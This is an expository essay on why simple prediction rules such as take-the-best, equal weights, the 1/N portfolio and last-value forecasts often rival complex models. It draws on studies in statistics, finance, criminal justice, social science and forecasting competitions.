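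Gigerenzer and Brighton report a test of take-the-best against multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue by least squares. The test used 20 datasets from fields including biology, psychology and economics, and one task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the training data better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new pairs, on average across the datasets. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, against 7.7 for regression. When the researchers asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to trail by 5 to 10 percentage points.

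In 2003, Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger competitors, including a neural network and a decision-tree program. These overtook it when trained on more than about 40% of the cities. But each method's score covered all the cities, including those it had trained on, which favours methods that overfit. Brighton repeated the test, scoring the methods only on unseen cities, and take-the-best came out ahead at every sample size.

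Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, extended the comparison using nine cues for each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. For each sample size, they split the cities at random 5,000 times, trained every method on pairs from one part and tested it on pairs from the other. The competitors included logistic regression, a decision tree, a single-layer neural network, a support vector machine and a program that copies the most similar past case. Take-the-best was the most accurate at nearly every sample size. But this is one small problem, in which no method could learn from more than a few dozen cities, and Brighton and Gigerenzer stress that the ranking of two methods can reverse as data accumulate.

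Their sixth competitor, greedy take-the-best, is the most informative about Ockham's razor. It differs from the ordinary version only in how it orders the cues. After choosing each cue, it recalculates the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs that are still undecided. Both versions choose an order and a direction for nine cues, so they pick from the same class of about 186 million possible rules and have the same number of parameters and the same capacity. The greedy version provably fits the training data better, yet it predicted worse, which no measure of simplicity based only on the model class can explain.

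The likely explanation is the amount of data behind each estimate. Ten cities make 45 pairs. If the first cue decides 25 of them, greedy take-the-best has at most 20 left for evaluating the second cue, and perhaps only two or three by the end, so its order of cues will change a lot from sample to sample. The ordinary version evaluates each cue on every pair that cue separates. This ignores the correlations between cues, which range from −0.25 to 0.54 in the city data, but it makes the order more stable.

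Brighton and Gigerenzer then built two artificial environments in which they knew the true answer, so they could measure bias and variance separately. In one, each object has all the cues of the object ranked below it and one more, so a cue is always right when it separates two objects. Ordinary take-the-best did better there. In the other, an object's cues spell out its rank in binary digits, so a later cue is fully reliable only when all the earlier cues tie. The greedy version, which takes account of this dependence, did better there. Bias played almost no role in either environment, and variance explained nearly all of the difference. Earlier theorists had expected take-the-best to do well in the binary environment because its first cue outweighs all the others combined. They had considered whether the rule could represent the truth, but not how reliably a small sample would reveal it.

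Brighton and Gigerenzer call this habit the "bias bias", a tendency to prefer models with low bias while paying little or no attention to variance. They illustrate it with a 2008 study by Wübben and Wangenheim of how companies identify customers who have stopped buying. A sophisticated probability model, fitted to 40 weeks of purchases, predicted which customers would be active in the next 40 weeks with accuracies of 75% for a clothing retailer, 74% for an airline and 77% for a music seller. A rule that treated customers as inactive after a set gap since their last purchase was 83%, 77% and 77% accurate. Low variance doesn't fully explain these results, though, because experienced managers had recommended the length of the gap, so the rule drew on years of knowledge that the probability model lacked.

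Averaging several models can reduce variance, just as simplifying a model can. If ten models have the same bias and variance, and their sampling errors are independent, their average has the same bias and a tenth of the variance. Models fitted to the same data share some of their errors, so averaging them reduces variance by less, but this reduction is the main reason a random forest usually predicts better than any one of its trees. Measured by its number of components, the forest is far more complex than a single tree. For this reason, Brighton and Gigerenzer argue that variance explains predictive success better than Ockham's razor does. Simplicity often lowers variance, but when it doesn't, it gives no advantage in prediction.

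### Heuristics as regularisation taken to the limit

The regression in the 20-dataset comparison had no regularisation, which leaves open whether take-the-best won because ignoring information helps or because nothing limited the regression's overfitting. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) addressed this by putting heuristics and regression on a single scale.

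They began with ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimise

squared training error + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

With θ at zero this is ordinary least squares, and a larger θ shrinks the weights towards zero. In Bayesian terms the penalty is a prior, which here means assuming before seeing the data that large weights are unlikely. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the modeller already knows the direction of each cue, for example that a higher place in the league can only help a team. They proved that as θ grows without limit, the weights approach zero but become equal to one another. Only the sign of the weighted sum matters when comparing two teams, so tiny equal weights give the same answers as weights of 1. In the limit, the model becomes a heuristic called tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each team.

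Take-the-best needs a different penalty, one that limits the use of overlap between cues. The method predicts the outcome separately for each cue, then follows whichever prediction is furthest from zero. Each prediction may draw on all the cues, but the penalty falls on every weight except that of the prediction's own cue. Without a penalty, every prediction matches that of ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, each prediction depends only on its own cue, with a weight of 2*v* − 1, where *v* is the cue's validity.

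Suppose three cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Two teams tie on the first cue, the second cue favours team A and the third favours team B. The three predictions are then 0, 0.6 in favour of A, and 0.2 in favour of B. The method picks A, as take-the-best would.

Parpart and colleagues then tried about 20 penalty strengths on the same 20 datasets, training on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and averaging over 1,000 random splits. With 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 of the 20 datasets and tallying beat it on 11, reproducing the earlier findings. But an intermediate penalty beat tallying on all 20 datasets and usually beat take-the-best too. The heuristics' advantage over regression also depended on the amount of data. When the task was to predict which of two houses sold for more, take-the-best predicted better with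 20 training pairs and regression predicted better with 100.

They also found that regression beat tallying when both were given the direction of every cue in advance. Regression with unrestricted weights can give a cue the wrong sign, which is worse than ignoring the cue. Much of the heuristics' advantage in small samples seems to come from avoiding such mistakes.

Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that heuristics succeed because they approximate a sensible strong prior. Their results support this as a claim about what is possible, but they are weaker as advice. The curves show accuracy on test pairs at every penalty strength, while a modeller with ten training pairs has to choose a strength without seeing the curve. Cross-validation on ten pairs would be very noisy. Take-the-best has no penalty strength to choose, which may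 be an advantage when data are that scarce.

### The equal-split portfolio

Investing shows how large the variance can become when a method has many quantities to estimate. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best trade-off between average return and risk. The method requires each asset's expected return, its variance, and its covariance with every other asset, a measure of how far the two move together. That makes 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50, and investors have to estimate all of them from past returns. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz split his own retirement money equally instead.

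DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, a draft of the study they published in 2009 as *Optimal versus naive diversification*, show how much a small estimation error can distort a portfolio. Suppose two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility (standard deviation of returns) of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the method recommends putting 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. The portfolio's true expected return is still 8%, the same as each asset's, but its volatility rises from 20% to about 26%.

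DeMiguel and colleagues compared an equal split with 14 versions of Markowitz's method, many of which include devices for reducing estimation error. They used seven datasets of monthly returns. Each method estimated its inputs from the previous ten years, chose a portfolio for the next month, and then moved forward a month. The researchers scored the portfolios on three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility
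- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio
- turnover, the amount of trading that the method requires

None of the 14 methods was consistently better than the equal split on any of these measures. The one with the best Sharpe ratio minimized variance without using expected returns or allowing negative holdings. Its lead over the equal split was not statistically significant on any dataset.

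The researchers also calculated how much history the basic Markowitz method would need before it could be expected to win. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, and the returns would have to follow the same pattern throughout. Investors normally use five or ten years. Most of the damage came from errors in the expected returns, and much less from errors in the covariances. The versions designed to handle estimation error also needed very long records.

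DeMiguel and colleagues proposed the equal split as a benchmark, not as a recommended investment strategy. They said optimisation should win when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than an equal split. Several groups have since presented optimised methods that beat it, and others have questioned how general those successes are. Li, in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, points to the choice of datasets. The optimised rules in that study significantly outperformed the equal split on no more than 10% of the datasets, and most of the rules did worse than it overall.

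In *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the 2009 study on six of its datasets with returns up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again no method beat the equal split on every dataset and measure, though more methods beat it in particular cases than in the original study.

Their results for the basic Markowitz method show the gap between fitting and predicting. On portfolios of US industries, its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.55 on the data used to fit it and 0.06 on later months, compared with 0.22 for the equal split. On 24 portfolios based mainly on company size and valuation, its Sharpe ratio on later months was much higher than the equal split's (0.42 against 0.19), but its certainty-equivalent return was lower (0.34% a month against 0.80%).

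Gelmini and Uberti also let the methods use all available past data instead of only the most recent ten years. This reduced trading costs, but still no method won consistently. Their longest series cover 41 years, about a sixth of the history that the 2009 calculation requires for 25 assets.

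## Why rough weights and few predictors come close to the best

Estimation error explains why a formula with fitted weights can predict worse than one without them, but not why the cruder formula predicts well. A lender who gave every applicant the same fixed score would have no estimation error, but couldn't tell who was likely to default. Equal weights and short lists of predictors work because in many problems they predict almost as well as the best possible formula, the one a modeller would find with unlimited data.

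### Overlapping predictors

People with high incomes tend to have been in their jobs longer and to have missed fewer payments, so each new fact about an applicant partly repeats the others. Hand worked out how quickly this uses up the gain from adding predictors. Suppose there are *d* predictors, every two of them have the same correlation *r*, and each has the same correlation *t* with the outcome, whose variance is 1. Hand's formula for the variance that remains when all *d* are known simplifies to

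V(d) = 1 − dt²/(1 + (d − 1)r)

The result is easy to check. The predictors are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal and only the sum of the predictors matters. The sum has variance *d* + *d*(*d* − 1)*r* and covariance *dt* with the outcome. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the fraction in the formula, which is the share of the outcome's variance that the sum accounts for.

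When *t* is 0.5 and the predictors don't overlap (*r* = 0), each one explains a quarter of the variance, so four together predict the outcome exactly. If *r* is also 0.5, the unexplained share of the variance is 0.75 with one predictor, 0.67 with two, 0.58 with five and 0.55 with ten, and it never falls below 0.5 however many are added.

The unexplained variance has a floor because each predictor combines a signal they all share with noise of its own. Adding predictors averages out the noise, but the shared signal accounts for only half of the outcome's variance. In general, the floor is 1 − *t*²/*r*, where *t* is each predictor's correlation with the outcome and *r* is the predictors' correlation with one another. The first predictor alone explains a fraction *r* of the variance that an unlimited number could explain, or 90% when *r* is 0.9.

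Each extra weight also adds estimation error. If the lender fits the weights by least squares to 50 cases, the expected error is about 0.65 with five of these predictors and 0.69 with ten.

Hand thought returns would diminish even faster in real problems, because modellers usually add the strongest predictors first. Robert Stine (2006), a statistician who also commented on Hand's article, answered with four invented predictors, each of which adds more than the last. Each is 0.25 times the outcome plus two noise terms, and the noise cancels when all four are added together. The best single predictor explains 3% of the variance, the best two explain 11%, three explain 24%, and all four explain 100%. Some of these predictors are negatively correlated with each other, and a negative *r* in Hand's formula also makes each addition worth more than the last.

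Stine claimed only that an invented example can support either side, not that such data are common. But he also had a real case where extra structure helped. He and Dean Foster built a regression model to predict bankruptcy, and it predicted far worse without interactions, which are terms that let the effect of one fact depend on another. A modeller who tried only simple formulas would have missed that improvement.

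Friedman raised a different objection, that redundant predictors add little to any method, old or new. Overlap among predictors is therefore a reason to stop collecting facts about applicants, but it doesn't show that a linear formula will use the existing facts as well as a boosted tree would.

### The flat maximum

Overlap between predictors also makes their exact weights less important. If income and job tenure rise and fall together, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes anyone's score. Statisticians call this the flat maximum, because accuracy falls so slowly as the weights move away from the best ones that quite different weights predict almost as well.

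Hand gives a short proof for the comparison with equal weights. In it, every predictor is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and a score is a weighted average of the predictors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

1. The covariance of two scores is a sum over all pairings of a predictor in one score with a predictor in the other. Each pairing contributes the two weights multiplied together and by the correlation between the two predictors.
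2. The correlation of the scores is their covariance divided by both standard deviations. Averaging variables with a variance of 1 can't produce a variance above 1, so neither standard deviation exceeds 1. If the covariance isn't negative, the correlation is therefore at least as large.
3. Now give one score equal weights. The covariance becomes a weighted average of the row averages in the correlation matrix, the table that lists every predictor's correlation with every predictor, including a 1 for itself.
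4. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest ingredient. So the equal-weight score correlates with any other score at least as highly as the smallest row average, as long as that average isn't negative.

Suppose three predictors have correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with one another. The rows of their correlation matrix average 0.70, 0.67 and 0.63, so any score with nonnegative weights has a correlation of at least 0.63 with the equal-weight score. The actual minimum is higher, at 0.78, and occurs when all the weight is on the third predictor.

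If an equal-weight score has a correlation of *c* with the best linear score, its correlation with the outcome is exactly *c* times that of the best score, because whatever the best score fails to explain is uncorrelated with every predictor. When the best weights for two uncorrelated predictors are 2 and 1, *c* is 0.95, so equal weights lose 5% of the best correlation. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.5 and the same best weights, *c* is 0.98.

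The proof does not cover negative weights, so the modeller has to know whether each predictor is positively or negatively related to the outcome. Its guarantee is also weak when some predictors have strong negative correlations with others, because a row average can then be close to zero.

### Improper linear models

The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected the best-known evidence that rough weights do well in practice. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he calls a linear model proper if its weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, as in regression. An improper model's weights are chosen some other way, such as by intuition, at random, or by setting them all equal.

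The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in the studies Dawes reviewed. For the random weights, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets per study and fixed only the signs in advance. The last column gives the training result for the best weights, which were fitted and scored on the same data.

| Task | Average human judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated | Best weights |
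|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 test scores) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 graduate students, 10 facts) | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings (111 graduate students, 3 facts) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse (3 features) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

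The ellipse study is the clearest case of a wrong formula that predicts well. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. A plain sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with that value, because raising any feature raises both the sum and the value.

Equal weights beat cross-validated regression on grades and faculty ratings but lost clearly on the psychiatric patients. Sample size accounts for much of this. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before it beats equal weights. The grades study had nine per predictor, and the psychiatric study had 78. The maximum was also less flat in the psychiatric data. Dividing the correlation for equal weights, 0.34, by the one for regression, 0.46, gives a *c* of 0.74, compared with 0.87 for grades and 0.89 for faculty ratings. Regression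 explained 21% of the variance in the psychiatric data and equal weights only 12%, so a clinic with those records would have had good reason to fit the weights.

Researchers had earlier built linear models of expert judges by regressing each judge's predictions on the facts the judge saw, and these models usually predicted the outcome better than the judge did. One explanation was that the model captured the judge's wisdom and left out the inconsistency. But Dawes's random weights, given the right signs, did about as well as the models of judges. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". The experts' useful contribution was to pick relevant facts and know their direction.

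Sometimes one variable predicts as well as several. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and on average they were right about 74% of the firms. Linear models were right about 78%. Dawes points out that using a single ratio, assets to liabilities, gives the right answer for 48 firms, or 80%. With 60 firms, the gap between 78% and 80% is about one firm, so the other ratios added no detectable accuracy.

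Equal weights can also be used when nobody has measured the outcome, which regression requires. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the city could not agree on how to trade off stopping an attacker against injuring people. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate the bullets on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, then weighted the three equally. The bullet they found stopped attackers better and was less likely to cause injury than the existing one, and the city council accepted it. Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were in contention, because for every other bullet, one of the eight was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on at least one. Any sensible weights would therefore have picked one of the eight.

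Rounding is a milder version of the same idea. *Psychological AI* (2023) describes a method for predicting whether defendants will turn up in court. The method selects a few predictors, fits a regression and rounds the weights.

### What the error rate leaves out

The flat maximum concerns scores, and there is even more room for error when a score only has to produce a yes or a no, because a classifier needs only to give the right class the highest probability. Friedman attributes part of the flat maximum in classification to this.

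Naive Bayes, one of the oldest classifiers, shows how much room for error there can be. It assumes that the facts about a case are independent within each class. The lender's records contain 200 defaulters and 800 borrowers who repaid, so the odds of default start at 1 to 4. Half of the defaulters had missed two or more payments, compared with one in 16 of those who repaid, so this fact multiplies the odds by eight, to 2 to 1. That is a 67% probability of default, which matches the records, where 100 of the 150 borrowers with that many missed payments defaulted.

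Now suppose the lender buys a credit report that only repeats the payment history. Naive Bayes treats the copy as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by eight again, to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. For borrowers with fewer missed payments, the double counting lowers the probability from the true 12% to 7%. All the probabilities are wrong, but every prediction is the same as before and the error rate is still 15%.

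Domingos and Michael Pazzani worked out the general case in 1997 to explain why naive Bayes did well on many datasets in which the facts obviously depended on each other. They proved that it can reach the lowest possible error rate even when its independence assumption is badly wrong, although its probabilities are reliable only if the assumption holds.

A large enough error in the estimated probability does change the prediction. Suppose a borrower who missed payments also has a guarantor, and that guarantors are three times as common among people who repay as among people who default, whatever their payment history. The true chance of default is 40%, but naive Bayes counts the missed payments twice, estimates 84%, and wrongly predicts default.

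Rankings go wrong sooner than yes-or-no predictions. Suppose one applicant missed payments but has a reassuring fact that is 20 times as common among people who repay, while another has a clean payment record and a slightly worrying fact that multiplies the odds of default by 1.5. Their true chances of default are 9% and 17%, but naive Bayes gives them 44% and 10%. It correctly predicts "repay" for both, so its error rate doesn't suffer, but a lender who used it to choose one of them for a loan would pick the riskier applicant. Friedman expects flexible methods to do better on rankings and probabilities because of cases like this one.

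### Two facts about a defendant

COMPAS is one of the most widely used programs for estimating whether a defendant in a US court will be arrested again. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with people recruited online, who each read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and guessed whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts about each defendant, compared with the 137 available to COMPAS. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the pooled guesses were right for 67% of 1,000 defendants and COMPAS for 65.2%, a difference that chance could explain.

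Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression on the seven facts. It was 66.6% accurate, against 65.4% for COMPAS, as Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports. Their regression on just two facts, age and number of previous convictions, did slightly better than COMPAS, according to Chicago Booth.

Comparing two facts with 137 exaggerates the contrast. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, note that COMPAS records a lot about a defendant's circumstances but uses relatively little of it in the risk score. They also argue that the volunteers had unusual help. Nearly every fact in the descriptions was already known to predict reoffending, and the volunteers learned after each guess whether they had been right. A judge reads a file full of irrelevant detail and seldom learns whether the defendant reoffended.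 As in Dawes's studies, someone had already chosen which facts to look at.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and found similar accuracy, with 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression. They then tested predictions of violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were arrested again. COMPAS and the regression were both 89% accurate, but so is predicting that nobody will be arrested. The volunteers were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% without it, because they overestimated the risk even after the researchers told them the true rate.

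Lin and colleagues also tested whether more information helps. Using records from two other states, they added ten facts, on topics such as employment and drug use, to the original five. Their regression became hardly any more accurate, because very few people had a risk above 50%, so the best guess was almost always "no". But it did get better at ranking people by risk. In the state where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that the regression rated riskiest, with all 15 facts, included 80% of those who returned. The half that the volunteers rated riskiest included 58%.

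An official deciding whom to supervise needs to rank people by risk. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) notes that practitioners typically sort people into high and low risk instead of predicting whether they will reoffend. So although the two-fact model shows that a short formula can match COMPAS on yes-or-no accuracy in one Florida county, it is much weaker evidence that the other facts are useless.

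There is stronger evidence that a linear formula is enough, at least for the data agencies usually hold. The 2022 review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* found that logistic regression predicted reoffending about as well as more complex methods such as random forests.

### Thirteen thousand facts about a child

The Fragile Families Challenge tested the value of extra predictors on a much larger scale. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, interviewing their parents and teachers and, later, the children themselves. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. The teams also received the results at age 15 for half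 of the families, and had to predict six outcomes for the others, including the child's school grades, eviction, and whether the main carer had been laid off.

The organisers scored the predictions on families whose results the teams had never seen. A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the training average for everyone, and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the squared error was a fifth lower than if the team had guessed the average for every child, so the typical error was only about 11% smaller.

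The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four predictors chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The comparison also slightly favoured the best entries, because the organisers picked them by their results on the same families.

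The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes. Combining entries barely helped, because they all went wrong on the same families, mainly those with unusual outcomes, such as when a child's grades were far above or below average.

This looks like a flat maximum on a large scale, although we can't tell from the challenge why the maximum was so low. Sara McLanahan, who led the Fragile Families study, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists are missing important variables. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families in depth and concluded that the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly.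 Sample size may also be part of the reason. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, which is hard for any method that has to discover which variables matter. A complex method might have gained more from 200,000 families.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that the scores for the yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare with one another because 6% of the training families had been evicted, while 21% had a carer who was laid off. Anyone who predicted that no family would be evicted would have been right about 94% of the time.

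A different kind of input may improve predictions more than a better way of weighting survey answers. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays written by people born in Britain in 1958. From these essays, language models predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education at least about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did. The result comes from one generation in one country. But a four-variable regression cannot take an essay as input, so here the complex method supplied a predictor that the simple one could not.

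## Forecasting when conditions change

Estimation error and overlapping predictors would limit complex models even if conditions stayed the same after data collection. In lending and many other fields, conditions change, so a model that learned last year's patterns correctly can still predict badly next year. A complex model's predictions may worsen more because it relies on finer details of the past.

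### Why fine details go out of date

Of the lender's 1,000 past borrowers, 850 had missed fewer than two payments, and the one-fact rule predicts "repay" for all 850. Suppose a decision tree finds that 60 of these 850 had large debts and a new job, and that 36 of the 60 defaulted. The tree predicts "default" for this group and makes 24 mistakes, while the rule makes 36. The tree therefore makes 12 fewer mistakes per 1,000 loans, which lowers the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Suppose also that the pattern is real, so that a million loans from the same years would show it too.

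Then the lender starts checking with new employers before it approves a loan, and the default rate in this group falls from 60% to 40%. Among the next 60 such borrowers, the tree makes 36 mistakes and the rule makes 24. The tree's error rate is now 1.2 points higher than the rule's, although the tree never overfitted.

The missed-payments pattern can survive a bigger change. Two-thirds of the borrowers with two or more missed payments defaulted, and "default" would still be the better guess if that share fell to 51%. Flexible methods usually pick up the strongest patterns first and then add weaker ones, which a smaller change can reverse. The weaker patterns also tend to depend on several conditions at once, so a change in any one can break them. Hand argued in 2006 that the coarse features simple methods capture are more likely to persist than the small ones elaborate methods add.

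This tendency has exceptions. A recession could bankrupt people with spotless payment records, which would hurt the one-fact rule more than a model that also used income. Hand quotes the credit-scoring expert Hoadley, who warns that any variable's relation to the outcome may change, so modellers shouldn't let any variable dominate. Unlike a rule based on a single fact, a formula that weights several facts equally follows that advice.

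Hand tested the argument on 92,258 customers who took out unsecured two-year loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. The bank had 17 facts about each customer, and 8.86% of the customers turned out to be bad risks. Hand fitted a decision tree and a linear discriminant rule to every second customer among the first 5,000. He then tested both on the other customers in that group and on every second customer after that, up to the 60,000th. Because bad risks were rare, he treated accepting one as about ten times as serious an error as rejecting a good customer.

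The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer, about when the bank could first have used it. The bank could not know that a two-year loan was good until two years had passed. It took on about 1,560 of these customers a month, so two years after the 5,000th customer it had reached roughly the 42,500th.

This evidence comes from one bank and compares one tree with one linear rule. The tree also had few bad risks to learn from, since only about 220 of its 2,500 training customers would have been bad risks. Hand reports that the tree's lead faded, not that the linear rule overtook it. He also notes that a bank could start earlier by using statistical methods that allow for unfinished loans.

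Similar problems arise even when no time passes. A rule for diagnosing patients at one hospital may work less well at another, because age, income and local referral habits affect who turns up for treatment. A lender learns the outcome only for applicants it accepted, so its records are not representative of the people who will apply. The definition of the outcome can also change. Lenders commonly count a customer as having defaulted after falling three months behind, but they may switch to four months if the economy changes, and a model that fitted the old definition very closely will then have been fitted to the wrong outcome.

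### Regularising more heavily

Friedman agreed that drift is a serious problem and that academics tend to overlook it, but he denied that it favours older methods. Almost every modern method has a regularisation setting, and a modeller who expects conditions to change can increase it.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a detail in the old records raises the average profit on certain loans by £100, and that a share *ρ* of this effect will remain in future. A simple model ignores the detail, a complex one adds the full £100 to its prediction, and a regularised one adds a fraction *k* of it. The detail then contributes a squared error of

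(100ρ − 100k)²

If *ρ* is 0.4, ignoring the detail (*k* = 0) gives a loss of 1,600, using it in full (*k* = 1) gives 3,600, and using half of it (*k* = 0.5) gives 100. In general, using the detail in full beats ignoring it only if more than half of the effect persists, while using half of it beats ignoring it whenever more than a quarter persists.

Cross-validation won't find the right *k*, because the whole £100 is still present in the held-back loans. Apart from estimation error, the *k* it selects will use all of the £100. Friedman likewise concluded that these methods lead to too little regularisation under drift, and he advised modellers to apply more than the methods select. A lender with several years of records can do better by fitting a model to the early years and testing it on the latest ones, which measures how much of each pattern has lasted.

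In his rejoinder, Hand accepted that heavier regularisation helps and that an old method's built-in rigidity may not be the right amount. But he argued that a modeller who has no idea how much regularisation is needed has no reason to expect the regularised modern method to beat the old one. The calculation above suggests he was too pessimistic, at least if some of the effect usually survives, because a rough guess at *k* works over a wide range.

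Hand also described a Catch-22. If he showed a simple classifier beating a complex one on data with dramatic drift, critics could always build a more elaborate model that allowed for the drift and beat the simple one. His defence of simple methods applied to changes that nobody suspects in advance. Friedman and Hand agreed that the risk depends on the field. Friedman expected drift to matter more in finance and consumer behaviour than in science and engineering, where the underlying laws are more stable. Hand thought this might explain why they saw the same evidence differently.

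### Last week's figure against Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. Its engineers had screened about 50 million search terms and kept the ones that best matched past official figures. The official figures took a week or two to appear, so an accurate estimate would have given an early warning.

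Google Flu Trends missed the start of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, outside the usual flu season. Google then revised it, increasing the number of search terms from about 45 to about 160. Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. People's reasons for searching had changed, partly because of news coverage, and so had Google's search engine. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

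In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues compared Flu Trends with a rule that uses one number, the share of doctor visits due to flu in the most recent week with data. The rule predicts that this week's share will be the same. Its average error was about half that of Flu Trends over the system's lifetime.

The comparison is weaker evidence for simplicity than it seems, because the two methods used different information. The last-value rule starts from the latest official figure, which Flu Trends didn't use between revisions. Lazer and colleagues found that the search estimates and the delayed official figures together predicted substantially better than either source alone. So the searches contained useful information that a somewhat more complex model could have used. Google's mistake was to fit the relation between searches and illness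 once and rely on it while it kept changing.

### How much history to use

The last-value rule copes with change because it forgets everything except the latest figure. But that figure is partly noise, and averaging several recent figures would cancel some of it. Suppose a quantity has a true level that moves at random each week, with a variance of *q* per step, and that each weekly measurement adds noise with a variance of 1. If a forecaster predicts the next measurement with the average of the last *n*, the expected squared error is

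1 + 1/n + q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n)

The 1 is the noise in the next measurement, 1/*n* is the noise left in the average, and the last term is the error added by using old data.

| Measurements averaged | Error if the level moves quickly (q = 1) | Error if the level hardly moves (q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (last value) | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 18.19 | 1.19 |

When the level moves quickly, averaging more than a few weeks is worse than using only the latest week. When it hardly moves, averaging ten weeks is much better than using one, but averaging fifty is still slightly worse than averaging ten. When conditions change, more data can make a forecast worse, which never happens in the examples with a fixed source of cases.

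Exponential smoothing, the best-known simple forecasting method, is a compromise between remembering and forgetting:

new forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous forecast

When *α* is 1, this is the last-value rule. A smaller *α* gives older values more influence, though a value's influence still shrinks by a constant proportion with each step. The forecaster estimates only one number, or a few more if the method also tracks trend and seasonality.

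### The M competitions

Researchers have compared simple forecasting methods with more elaborate ones in the M competitions, named after their organiser, Spyros Makridakis. The competitions grew out of a 1979 study in which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon found simple methods at least as accurate as sophisticated ones on 111 time series. The main sophisticated method was ARIMA, a family of models that predict a series from weighted combinations of its past values and past errors. An analyst chose a suitable form of ARIMA for each series by following the standard procedure, developed by George Box and Gwilym Jenkins.

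The table gives one margin for each contest. The first three come from *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020). The others come from the organisers' reports, *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) and *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023). The contests used different error measures and benchmarks, so a larger margin doesn't always mean a bigger achievement.

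| Contest | Series | Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 study | 111 | Exponential smoothing over ARIMA | 2.6% |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | Theta, a simple method, over ARIMA | 1% |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | A statistical and neural hybrid over an average of simple methods | 9.4% |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | Boosted trees over exponential smoothing | 22.4% |
| M6 (2022–23) | 100 assets | Teams that beat both benchmarks, over equal probabilities | at most 2.2% |

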